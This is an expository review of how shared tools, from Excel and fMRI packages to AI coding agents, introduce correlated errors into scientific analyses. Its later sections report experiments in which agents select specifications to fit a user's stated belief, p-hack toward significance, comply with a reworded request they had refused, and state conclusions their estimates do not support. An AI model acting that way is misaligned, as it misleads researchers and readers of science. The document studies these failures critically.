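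The researchers also trained a small model, Fisher-R1, on thousands of artificial tasks with known answers. Its larger version made the right decision on 66% of the hard tasks, ahead of GPT-5.4. The smaller version failed 213 tasks under the stricter standard. It specified the statistical model or study design wrongly in 78 of them and mishandled problems in the data in 65. The researchers found no case in which it chose the right sample and analysis but miscalculated the p-value.

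## What happens when many scientists inherit the same choice from a tool?

Researchers may notice that someone else has handled missing data badly when their own methods give different results. But if they all took the same method from the same tool, their results agree and nobody has a reason to question it. Ordinary software caused this problem several times before language models wrote any code, and some of the inherited mistakes lasted for decades.

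### Gene names that turned into dates

Biologists used to write the gene Septin 2 as SEPT2, which Excel by default converts to 2 September. MARCH1 becomes 1 March, and the identifier 2310009E13 becomes 2.31E+13, as if it were a number in scientific notation. Barry Zeeberg and colleagues noticed such conversions while processing gene data and warned other researchers about them in *Mistaken Identifiers* (2004).

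Twelve years later, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, searched the supplementary files of 18 journals. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel format, 704 (about 20%) contained converted names. In the journal that had published the 2004 warning, the share was 13.8%.

Because this second report got a lot of attention, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, expected to find fewer errors afterwards, but the share of affected papers was 30% in 2014 and 31% in 2020. These figures are higher than 20% partly because the team searched more journals and looked for five-digit numbers, which is how a spreadsheet stores a date. They therefore show that publicity did little to reduce the problem, but not that it got worse.

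The conversion also depends on the program, its version and the computer's language. Ziemann and colleagues found that Google Sheets left gene names alone but LibreOffice converted them. Abeysooriya and colleagues tested both programs five years later and found the reverse. On a computer set to Italian or Spanish, the gene AGO2 can become 2 August.

The committee that names human genes eventually changed the names, so that SEPT1 became SEPTIN1. In October 2023, Microsoft widely released a setting that turns off the conversion, according to MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023). That was 19 years after the first warning, and users still have to find the setting. The setting also doesn't work while a macro is running, as Microsoft's Chirag Fifadra notes in *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*.

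Some scientists think these errors rarely affect a paper's conclusions. They may well be right, because many of the errors probably arise after the analysis, when researchers prepare files for publication. The next case involves the analysis itself.

### One assumption in three brain-imaging packages

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. Many studies look for clusters of active voxels. Analysis software first marks every voxel whose p-value is below a preliminary threshold, often 0.01 or 0.001. It then calculates whether a cluster of adjoining marked voxels is larger than chance would produce.

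This calculation requires a description of how similar the noise is in voxels a given distance apart. The three most common packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, all used a bell-shaped curve, which falls to almost nothing beyond a short distance. In real scans the similarity fades more slowly, so noise alone produces large clusters more often than the packages calculated.

Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson drew random groups from scans of healthy people at rest and tested for brain activity related to tasks that nobody had performed, so every significant cluster was false. The false positive rate should have been 5%. *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015) reported rates of up to 60%. The journal version, *Cluster failure* (2016), which covers 3 million analyses, reported a maximum of 70%.

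The preliminary threshold made the most difference, and most researchers kept their software package's default. FSL's default of 0.01 produced more false positives than SPM's default of 0.001. About 65% of studies that used FSL and 70% of those that used SPM kept the default, so a laboratory's risk of false positives depended partly on which package it used.

The tests also uncovered a bug that had been in AFNI for 15 years. One of its programs simulated noise to estimate how large chance clusters can be, but it mishandled the edges of the image, so its p-values were too small. AFNI's maintainers replied in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017) that the bug had added at most about 5 percentage points to the false-positive rate. They also pointed out that 70% was the highest rate in more than 3,000 simulated cases. Most rates were between 15% and 40% with a threshold of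 0.01, and between 5% and 15% with 0.001.

Cox and colleagues were defending their own software, but they took these ranges from the critics' data. The ranges are a fairer summary than the maximum, though they are still mostly far above 5%. The assumption shared by all three packages also did more harm than the bug in one of them. A laboratory that distrusted AFNI and repeated its analysis in SPM with the same threshold would probably have found nothing wrong.

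Researchers took so long to discover the problem because they had rarely tested these methods on real scans, which are expensive. fMRI was about 20 years old when Eklund and colleagues ran such a test, and they could do so only because laboratories had begun to share their data.

### Factor analysis and single cells

Psychologists use factor analysis to look for a few traits that underlie many measurements. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, criticise a popular recipe nicknamed Little Jiffy. The researcher runs a principal components analysis, which condenses the measurements into combined scores, and keeps every score that accounts for more variation than a single measurement does. The researcher then applies varimax, a procedure that makes the scores easier to interpret while keeping them uncorrelated. The first two steps are the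 defaults in SPSS.

Their example comes from a 1967 article by J. Scott Armstrong about a fictional company that measures 63 metal boxes in 11 ways. The measurements all depend on five properties: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. The recipe produces three scores instead of five and combines density with cost per pound, which are unrelated. Yet the three scores account for 90.7% of the variation, which a researcher could easily take as a sign of success.

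Armstrong knew the result was wrong because he had made up the data. He blamed factor analysis in general, while Preacher and MacCallum blame the choices in the recipe he followed. They list warnings from 1979, 1986, 1993, 1995 and 1999 that had little effect, and they think repeated use of a poor method encourages further use. A language model trained on published code may have learned to use the same method.

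In other cases two packages give different results although neither is plainly wrong. Most biologists who measure gene activity in single cells use Seurat (in R) or Scanpy (in Python), and many assume the two do the same thing. *The impact of package selection and versioning on single-cell RNA-seq analysis* (Rich, Moses and colleagues, 2024) compared them on the same blood cells with default settings. Both packages removed the same poor-quality cells, but of the genes that either one then selected for the rest of the analysis, only 22% were selected by both.

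At the end of the analysis, Seurat's list of significant marker genes, which distinguish one group of cells from another, was about 50% longer than the other package's. The packages differ in how they correct for multiple tests, how they treat tied values and which genes they exclude before testing. Once Rich and colleagues matched these settings and the groups of cells, the two lists of marker genes were 99% the same.

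This comparison appeared seven years after Scanpy's release. Rich and colleagues say that researchers often choose between the packages based on which programming language they prefer. If a coding assistant writes Python unless the user asks for R, the user gets Scanpy and all its defaults without considering either package.

### Why twenty studies can be worth two

Suppose n studies estimate the same effect. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two studies have a correlation of ρ. To get the variance of their mean, add up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and divide by n²:

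variance of the mean = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding studies shrinks the term (1 − ρ)/n but doesn't change ρ. The table assumes 20 studies and σ² = 1. The last column gives the false-positive rate for a reviewer who averages the studies and wrongly treats them as independent.

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the mean | Equivalent number of independent studies | False-positive rate |
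|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 20 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.145 | 6.9 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 0.288 | 3.5 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 1.9 | 55% |

At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand studies would be worth only about two independent ones.

A shared tool creates this correlation through b, the gap between what a specification measures and the quantity the paper's claim is about. If 20 teams make different choices, some gaps are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel out in the average. If all 20 accept the same line of code, they share one gap, and the average of their results approaches θ + b instead of θ. The correlation ρ is the share of the error variance that comes from the common source.

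The 0.5 is only an illustration. The correlation would be close to zero where the choice hardly affects the estimate, as with the choice between euros and contracts in the question about clients' share of trading. A tool also adds little correlation if most researchers would have made the same choice without it.

A replication removes the chance error of the first sample, but it doesn't remove b if the second team uses the same tool. Suppose another team repeats the imaginary trial of the useless treatment with new patients, and its assistant also writes the line that deletes incomplete rows. The treatment will again seem to raise the recovery rate by about 7 percentage points, and readers will take this as confirmation.

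Even false positives that come from noise can repeat across studies. Eklund and colleagues found that false clusters appeared most often in the posterior cingulate, a region near the back of the brain where the noise is unusually smooth. Two laboratories using the same software could both report activity there and seem to confirm each other's findings.

### A package default and a model's suggestion

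A package default is at least the same for everyone who runs the same version with the same settings, and it is usually documented. AFNI's public log entry for 12 May 2015 describes the repair of the 15-year-old bug and names an option that restores the old calculation. Anyone who doubts an older paper can run both calculations and compare the results.

Users can miss a change even when it is documented. The AFNI change was listed as minor in its log. Cell Ranger, which prepares data for Seurat and Scanpy, began counting introns by default between versions 6 and 7. Introns are stretches of RNA that cells normally cut out before making a protein. The change affected every later step of the analysis, but Rich and colleagues could measure its effect because both versions were still available.

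A model's suggestions have no comparable manual. They depend on the wording of the request and on chance. For example, when Claude agents received identical instructions, some used dollars and others used shares. Readers therefore can't tell which measure a study used from a methods section that names only the model.

An update can also change which methods a model tends to use. For example, older OpenAI models sometimes averaged relative changes, but GPT-5.2 did not. Huang and colleagues used a fixed version of GPT-5.2, dated 11 December 2025, so that it couldn't change during the experiment. People who use a chat product normally get whatever version the company currently offers. Once the company withdraws an old version, nobody can repeat a request on it.

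On the other hand, a saved script can be a better record than a spreadsheet. If a script deletes incomplete rows, anyone can find the line that does it, but an Excel file doesn't record that the gene name SEPT2 was converted to a date.

But a script doesn't record everything. If a model writes a command to find marker genes with Seurat and leaves the other settings blank, versions 4 and 5 give noticeably different lists. The result then depends on which package the model picked and which version was installed, and the researcher may have chosen neither.

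### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If models from different companies made unrelated mistakes, a mix of models across a field would keep ρ low. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions to test whether models' mistakes are unrelated. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

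| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. If this pattern has continued, today's much stronger models may be less independent of one another than the ones in the study.

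Some of this agreement may not reflect errors in the models. Certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also agree more often than random guessers. The answer key may also be wrong on some questions, and if two models give the true answer to one of these, the method counts it as a shared error. That would affect the most accurate models most, because they make few real errors.

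Multiple-choice questions are also quite different from data analysis. Kim and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, in which the code a model wrote varied less than the code in its training data. Changing the prompt or the temperature didn't solve this. But the study concerns variety within one model, so it can't show whether different models tend to write similar code.

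The finance experiments with agents suggest that the answer depends on which choice is inherited. Codex and Claude agents usually measured trading volume differently from each other, so researchers in a field that used both would at least have noticed a disagreement. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both tended to leave outliers alone, so a second model would usually have made the same choice as the first.

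This also limits how well one model can check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. A model that reviews analysis code could overlook a bad filter for the same reason.

### When sharing a choice helps

A shared choice can be better than what most people would have chosen for themselves. SPM's default threshold protected many researchers from the highest false-positive rates, including some who had presumably never thought about the threshold. About the same share of FSL's users relied on its default, but that default was worse and exposed them to those rates.

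GPT-5.2's tendency to fit a trend is another example, since it avoids the bias from averaging relative changes, which is worst with daily data. On the question about market efficiency, the middle 80% of the reported estimates spanned about 7.5 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 27 for the human teams. The wider spread among the human teams doesn't seem to be due to weak teams. Eight teams ranked in the top quarter for researcher quality, reproducibility and peer ratings, and their typical results were close to those of the rest.

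A shared mistake is also easier to correct once somebody has found it. When AFNI's maintainers repaired their program, everyone who installed the new version got the repair. If hundreds of laboratories had each made a different mistake, each would have had to find its own. Users of all three packages can now run a permutation test, which shuffles the data thousands of times to see how large chance clusters get. This test doesn't rely on the bell-shaped curve. Artefacts such as signals from large veins raised its false-positive rate in some tests, but it was much more reliable than the old calculation.

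Corrections worked best when they changed the tool. Warnings to users had little effect on gene names or on factor analysis, because each new researcher met the same default. This gives some reason for optimism about language models, since a company that trains a bad default out of its model can change the code that all its users receive.

Repairing the tool does not correct papers already published. Finding the affected papers requires knowing which ones used the faulty setting. Eklund's team first wrote that its results cast doubt on some 40,000 fMRI studies, then corrected this. Nichols estimated in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, that around 3,500 papers used the worst threshold. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) later put the number at about 2,500 out of 23,000.

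They could make such estimates because many fMRI papers name the package and the threshold. Ziemann and colleagues could find gene-name errors by searching the published files for dates. Suppose a widely used model turns out to have mishandled missing incomes for six months. If a paper said only that the authors wrote their code with an AI assistant, readers could not tell whether the error had affected its results unless the authors had also published their scripts.

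## Do models look for the result the researcher wants?

A bad default pushes every user's result the same way, whatever they hope to find. But researchers usually hope for a particular result, and many mention it when they ask for code. If a model adjusts its analysis to favor that result, two researchers with opposite hypotheses could both get support from the same data.

This tendency to favour what the user seems to want is called sycophancy, and it differs from a lack of skill. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's intelligence, which includes choosing good methods, from integrity, which means not letting outside pressure change the conclusion. A model that normally chooses good methods might still abandon them when a user pushes for a particular answer.

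Several experiments in 2026 tested this with prompts ranging from a description of the analyst's beliefs to an order to support the hypothesis by any means. Their results seem to conflict. Stated beliefs led agents to opposite conclusions in one experiment but had little effect in two others. Agents also refused one of the bluntest requests but complied with a more polite version.

### Agents with a stated belief

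In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou had Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 analyse whether immigration affects support for social programmes, a question Breznau and colleagues had given to human teams. Half of the agents received a prompt describing a scientist who wants much tougher immigration laws and thinks immigration undermines support for such programmes. The other half received a prompt describing a scientist who wants much looser laws and thinks immigration may even increase support. Both prompts then asked for a rigorous analysis based on the agent's best statistical judgement.

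Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, with all its earlier results in its input. It then had to choose one of the 100 models as its main finding. There were 20 agents for each belief.

Agents with the pro-immigration prompt tended to report as their main finding that immigration increases support, while the others tended to report that it reduces support. On average, the two groups' estimates of the change in support for each additional percentage point of immigrants differed by 2 percentage points. Agents given opposite beliefs also reported different results on three other questions, about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

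The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real relationship. The gap shrank from 2 percentage points to 0.8. The remaining gap is strong evidence that the agents chose analyses based on the results. In shuffled data, nobody can know in advance which measure of immigration will give a negative estimate, so an agent can match its estimates to its belief only by looking at the estimates before choosing or by luck. Luck remains possible because the researchers used only one shuffled dataset, but the agents' logs are also evidence that they chose based on the results.

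In the first round on the real data, before the agents had any results to react to, the two groups' estimates were nearly identical. The gap grew over the next nine rounds and widened again when each agent picked its main finding. The logs contain an example of how this happened. Two agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent took them as evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted them and planned to adjust for this. Such an adjustment is standard advice and applied equally to both agents, but only the agent with the unwelcome result brought it up.

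Pro-immigration agents also measured immigration more often by yearly arrivals, which tended to give positive estimates, and less often by the share of immigrants in the population, which tended to give negative ones. But the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because a gap remained when the researchers prescribed both the measure of immigration and the outcome.

According to Miao, Pritchard and Zou, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between human teams with opposite views. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment. It sorts 42 human teams by how strongly they believed the hypothesis, while Borjas and Breznau sorted teams by their views on immigration policy. Researchers also still dispute whether ideology influenced the human teams' results at all.

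The agents diverged much more than people in their z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error). The difference between the two groups was 5.7 for agents and only 0.6 for human teams, so the agents' opposite conclusions also looked far more certain.

The prompt was stronger than a passing remark about one's beliefs. It included an instruction for the agent to trust its own judgement about which findings were most credible and important, and each of the ten rounds began with a reminder to recall its perspective. Scientists would rarely repeat their opinion that often when asking for a regression.

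### Reviews of the finished reports

Most of these reports looked sound. One AI agent repaired problems such as wrong standard errors, and then another, running GPT-5.4, judged whether each report contained a major methodological error. It passed 137 of 160 reports (86%), and reports from opposite beliefs passed about equally often. The gaps above include only reports that passed. People with PhD-level training in statistics then reviewed 40 of the reports, with three reviewers per report, and a majority passed 31 (78%).

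The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, or 70%, which the paper describes as moderate agreement. But if one reviewer passes 86% of reports at random and another passes 78%, they will both pass or both fail the same report about as often:

0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22 ≈ 0.70

So the reviews show that most of the reports seem acceptable, but not that either kind of reviewer can pick out the bad ones.

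Neither kind could have detected the search, because they saw a summary of one specification and not the other 99 models. The summary had about as much detail as a typical paper, and they were told to pass any analysis that a competent researcher could defend. A model that an agent chose for its result can meet that standard, since p-hacking doesn't require any single test to be wrong.

### Beliefs that made little difference

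Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents a similar belief about the same question and found almost no effect on the results. Their prompt began by describing a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favours tougher laws. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each with this opening and 20 times each without it.

The average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents, slightly away from the stated belief. The number of conclusions in favour of the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex. These increases could easily be chance, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

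The paper also reports that the belief changed the agents' methods. For example, Claude Code included more countries, and Codex more often adjusted for stable differences between countries and between years. This evidence is weak because none of the individual changes was statistically detectable, and the changes in one agent were unrelated to those in the other. The differences may just be ordinary variation between runs.

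The average estimate isn't a good test of selection, though. Suppose two agents run the same 100 models, with estimates spread evenly around zero. One reports an estimate of −0.02 as its main finding, and the other reports +0.02. Their averages are identical, but their reports give readers opposite findings. The paper's count of final conclusions would detect this selection, but with 20 runs it is also the least precise measure.

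Bertran and colleagues audited a larger set of 4,946 analyses, covering three datasets, four models (two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family) and five prompts. One prompt was neutral. A sceptical prompt added that the hypothesis was probably false. An enthusiastic prompt told the agent to assume that the hypothesis was true and described the analysis as the last piece of evidence needed for a manuscript. The remaining two prompts told the agent to search for support. The difference between the sceptical and enthusiastic prompts was modest compared with the effect of these two.

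This experiment left less room for selection than the one with 100 models. It prescribed the estimand and didn't require the agents to run a set number of models.

### A request for a finding

A researcher can encourage a model to search for a result without saying which one. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four agents simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Depending on the agent, 54% to 98% of runs reported a significant result, compared with the 5% expected from a test chosen in advance. The rate was 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol.

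An analyst who reports the best of 15 independent tests will find a false positive about 54% of the time. It takes about 41 tests to reach 88% and about 76 to reach 98%. The agents didn't necessarily run that many, since they could have looked at the data and tested only what seemed promising.

The request is fair even though it asks for a finding where none exists, because an agent can correctly reply that it found nothing convincing. It can also report the best result and explain that it is the best of many. The harm comes from presenting a p-value as if it came from a single planned test.

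Some agents did correct for multiple tests, but this didn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent looks at 40 unrelated comparisons, none of them real, and formally tests only the five with the largest differences. To correct for five tests, it lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01. If any of the 40 comparisons would pass that threshold, at least one of the five tests will be significant, which happens 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%, of the time. The rate is this high because the correction doesn't account for the 35 comparisons that the agent discarded after looking.

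Gunsilius and colleagues tested whether agents had chosen their analyses of real data based on the results. They reran the agents on random parts of each dataset and checked whether the agents chose the same analysis more often when its result looked favourable. The models differed. When asked for the most statistically compelling result from the data in David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis if the result looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same specification, so its choice did not vary with the result.

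When analyzing data on immigration and social policy, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but it was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant as when it was not. An agent's statement that it avoided p-hacking is therefore poor evidence that it did.

### Orders to find support

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, a study of 640 runs, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) asked models outright for significant results, using four published studies that had found no significant effect. According to *p-hacking-skills*, the documentation for a program that measures the effects of p-hacking, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex both refused the explicit request and called it misconduct.

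Both agents complied when the researchers reworded the request and asked for an upper bound on the estimate, to be found by exploring alternative approaches and reporting the most significant one. The agents wrote loops that ran through many combinations of settings and ranked the results by significance. The two requests call for nearly the same computation, so the refusal seems to have depended on the wording and not on what the code would do.

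The reworded request can be legitimate, because a reader may well want to know how large an effect the data could support under favourable assumptions. *p-hacking-skills* recommends that an agent compute the upper bound and label it as the maximum of a search, instead of refusing. The number becomes misleading if a researcher copies it into a paper as the main estimate.

Such a search can be short. The documentation describes a simulated dataset with no effect and 25,920 possible specifications, of which 1,268 were significant. The nearest significant one differed from the planned analysis in only three choices: how to define the outcome, which stable differences to adjust for and how to calculate the standard errors. A simple search started from the planned analysis and kept whatever change improved the result. It reached significance 64% of the time, after trying about 25 specifications.

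In two prompts, Bertran and colleagues told agents to search for support for the hypothesis but presented this as a respectable task, a stress test of how strongly the data could be made to support it. Both prompts asked for an exhaustive search, tests that count only effects in the expected direction, and robustness checks that would reinforce the conclusion. The stronger prompt added, in capital letters, that the agent must reach this goal. It also said that the user didn't care how.

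The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with this prompt than with the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. These figures compare two extremes, so the difference from a neutral prompt is smaller. The largest gap was in a randomised trial of AI tools for programmers, so random assignment evidently doesn't prevent an agent from choosing among ways to analyse a trial. Bertran and colleagues think the gaps differ because the underlying effects differ in strength, and a result already close to the threshold is easier to push across it.

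The AI auditor rejected 53% and 57% of the runs with the two search prompts, compared with 21% to 23% for the other three. Unlike the reviewers who passed most of the belief-driven reports, this auditor could read the full transcript of each run, including analyses that the final report left out. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between prompts but didn't close it. The auditor also rejected some models' runs much more often than others'. With the search prompts, it rejected over 80% of one Qwen model's runs but less than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

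### When the conclusion moves and the estimates don't

In another test, Alizadeh and colleagues explicitly told agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies.

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to select | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates that were significantly negative | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
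| Runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The share of Claude Code's conclusions that favoured the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates behind them changed too little to distinguish from chance. Someone who read only the conclusions would have thought that the evidence was overwhelming, even though the table of estimates suggested that the instruction had hardly any effect.

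One run shows how this could happen. The model noted that 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction and declared the hypothesis supported. But the estimates came from overlapping data, so they could all point the same way by chance.

The researchers attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included a rule, set in advance, for what would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being significantly negative. With the instruction to select, only eight included one. Of the 12 runs without a rule, at least ten supported the hypothesis.

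This explanation seems incomplete, because three fewer plans with rules can't account for 16 more conclusions in favour of the hypothesis. Since 18 runs supported it in total, at least six of the eight runs that stated a rule must have supported it too. The drop in the number of conclusions that cited a rule from the plan, from ten to two, fits better. Writing down a rule seems to have given little protection when the agent didn't use it in its conclusion.

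Human researchers can also reach conclusions that don't match their estimates. Among the 73 human teams, the share of results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded. But nobody told those teams to find support, so it isn't clear whether people would have resisted that instruction better than Claude Code.

### Why the experiments disagree

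The table lists the prompts roughly from the weakest push to the strongest.

| What the prompt added | Experiment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A belief, stated once | Alizadeh and colleagues | No detectable change in estimates or conclusions |
| A hypothesis described as true or false | Bertran and colleagues | Modest change in conclusions |
| A belief, with a reminder in each of ten rounds | Miao, Pritchard and Zou | Opposite conclusions |
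| A request for one compelling finding | Gunsilius and colleagues | 54% to 98% significant with no real effects |
| An instruction to select supporting results | Alizadeh and colleagues | Large change in Claude Code's conclusions, little in Codex's |
| A request for the most significant upper bound | Asher and colleagues | Both agents searched |
| A plain request for significance | Asher and colleagues | Both agents refused |
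| An order to find support by any means | Bertran and colleagues | Support 34 to 66 points above the sceptical prompt |

A belief had the most effect where the agent had to run many models, could see how each one turned out, and then had to choose one, so the strength of the push doesn't explain the results by itself. There was almost no gap in the first round, which suggests that the belief had little effect until there were results to choose from. If the researchers had stopped after that round, their findings might have closely resembled those of the experiments in which beliefs made little difference.

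The size of the difference also depends on what is compared. Miao, Pritchard and Zou compared two opposite beliefs, which should give roughly twice the difference of comparing one belief with none.

Models also differ, and not only by age. The same instruction to select results changed Claude Code's conclusions but barely affected Codex's. In the minimum wage experiment, however, an OpenAI model favoured significant results and an Anthropic model did not, so neither company's models are reliably the safer choice. Gunsilius and colleagues report that the latest models seem to resist steering by a stated belief. But when asked for a finding, Claude Opus 5.5, one of those models, still reported a significant one in more than half of the datasets without effects. A model that resists a user's opinions will evidently still search for a finding if the user asks for one.

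Nobody has yet separated these explanations by changing one feature at a time. An obvious test would be to repeat the 100-model experiment using a current AI model, with and without the reminders, and with one round instead of ten.

### A hypothesis mentioned in passing

Suppose an economist writes, "I think the training course raises wages. Write code to test this." Even if she runs the code herself and the model has no results to choose from, her stated belief could affect the code. The model might write a one-sided test for an increase in wages. If the estimate is positive, this halves the p-value, so 0.08 becomes 0.04. She might not notice, and a reader who assumes the test was two-sided would overestimate the strength of the evidence.

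An agent could also choose an analysis for its results, but the evidence suggests that a single mention of a hypothesis usually has only a small effect. Bertran and colleagues likewise expect that when people use coding assistants, passive framing will cause modest shifts and explicit or repeated encouragement will cause much larger ones.

The economist's next messages may therefore matter more than her first. She might reply that the p-value is 0.12 and ask whether there is a better way to handle the outliers, and then whether to adjust for age. Each question is reasonable, but together they resemble the ten rounds of the belief experiment, with each message reminding the model what she hopes to find. She can also stop as soon as she likes the answer. None of these experiments tested such a conversation with a real person, and Gunsilius and colleagues explicitly assume that the researcher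 doesn't change the prompt after seeing results.

Neutral wording may help a little. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic a model is. The paper concerns chatbots in general, not data analysis, but the economist can easily ask whether the course changes wages instead of asking for code to show that it raises them. She should also compare the model's written conclusion with the estimates, since the conclusion can change while the estimates stay the same. Copying the conclusion into her paper unchecked is silent drift even if the code is correct.

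A researcher can get the result she wants without a sycophantic model by running a neutral one several times. Each run in the belief experiment took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, 40% of the agents reported a decline in trading volume. Someone who hoped for a decline and ran such an agent three times would have about a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of getting at least one such answer. She wouldn't have told any of the agents what she wanted, and none of their transcripts would show that she had selected among the runs.

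## Do scientists check the code they accept?

A line of code that drops the wrong patients does little harm if the researcher notices it before publishing. Unlike reviewers who see only the finished report, she has the script and the data and can check anything that seems odd. It is harder to know how often researchers do check, and much of the evidence is self-reported.

### What researchers say they do

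The largest source is the 527 written accounts that O'Brien and colleagues collected in 2025. Each respondent described one recent task and how they decided the AI tool's output was acceptable. Besides data handling, graphs and statistics, the main tasks were debugging (17%) and mathematical or scientific computing (12%).

The table shows how common each check was among the 506 usable accounts, some of which mention several checks. The last column applies each check to the earlier imaginary trial, in which a script makes a useless treatment look beneficial by deleting 150 patients who missed a visit.

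| Check | Share of accounts | Would it reveal the deleted patients? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the code | 53% | No, the script finishes normally |
| Inspect the output | 23% | Only if it shows the number of patients |
| Read the code | 19% | Only if the reader asks whom the line removes |
| Inspect a graph | 16% | No, bars at 62.5% and 55.6% look normal |
| Use domain knowledge or intuition | 11% | Probably not, since a benefit of 7 points is believable |
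| Compare with a known result | 8% | Yes, if the known result counts everyone |
| Run automated tests | 3% | Only if a test checks the number of rows |
| Ask another person | 2% | Only if that person sees the code or the patient numbers |

These shares are minimums because O'Brien and colleagues counted only what people wrote. Someone who mentioned looking at a plot, for example, didn't count as having run the code. Respondents may also use formal checks more often than they described, since 34% said they regularly use code review and 29% unit tests. But they may skip these checks for the small jobs they give to an AI tool.

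Some respondents checked the code carefully. One made two small files for which the right answer was obvious and ran the code on those first. But another admitted that the longer and more complicated a script became, "the less I read it". In 26 of the 121 accounts about data handling, the only check mentioned was running the code.

Researchers were most confident when judging graphs, averaging 4.32 out of 5, compared with 4.07 for other tasks. One wrote that a plot is "literally visually validated". Looking at a plot is enough to check its colours and fonts, but it doesn't reveal whether the axis limits removed some points before the package fitted a trend line.

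O'Brien and colleagues found no detectable link between people's confidence in their checking and which methods they used, or how many. Confidence was more closely related to trust in the tool (a correlation of 0.33) and to people's belief that they could have done the task without it (0.30). Neither relationship is strong. Trust in the tool accounts for about 11% of the variation in confidence.

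The accounts may be too brief to reveal a link, or trust in the tool may replace some checking. The data are insufficient to tell which explanation is right. The checks people reported also varied little with programming experience, although those with less than about four years tended to trust the tool more than themselves, and those with more experience tended to trust themselves more.

Less evidence comes from watching people work. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Ken Gu and colleagues observed 22 professional analysts verifying AI-generated analyses. The analysts first checked what the tool had done. When something looked wrong, they examined the data and asked whether the result made sense. This order works well for errors that look strange, but an analyst who sees a believable number has no reason to go on to the second check.

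### What a successful run rules out

Running a script tests whether the computer can carry out each command. If the script misspells a column name or tries to open a missing file, it stops with an error. But if it deletes incomplete rows and reduces the data from 1,000 patients to 850, no error appears, because deleting rows is a valid command and every later command works just as well on the smaller dataset. The computer can't check the number of patients unless someone specifies how many there should be.

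A check can expose an error only if the error would change the check's result. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish checks that rely only on the exchange between the researcher and the tool from those that bring in independent evidence, such as a calculation by hand or a second implementation. Asking the same AI tool to explain its code belongs to the first group. The tool may accurately describe a step that deletes data without giving any reason to think the deletion was wrong.

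Coding agents already run their own code. Galiani and colleagues gave 40 econometric tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, either as chatbots that only wrote a script or as agents that also ran and revised it. The success rate rose from 79% with chatbots to 97% with agents, which cost three to five times as much.

The improvement was large but uneven, because about half of the silent failures remained. If agents had removed every visible failure and exactly half of the silent ones, 100 attempts would divide roughly as follows.

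| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 79 | 97 |
| Visible failure | 15 | 0 |
| Wrong value without any error | 6 | 3 |

On these numbers, a script that runs is more reliable if it comes from an agent. Three in 100 would be wrong, compared with 6 in 85 (about 7%) from a chatbot. But the most common check in the survey would no longer catch anything, because the agent has already done it. The researcher would also see hardly any crashes, so she would have fewer reminders that the tool makes mistakes.

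### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

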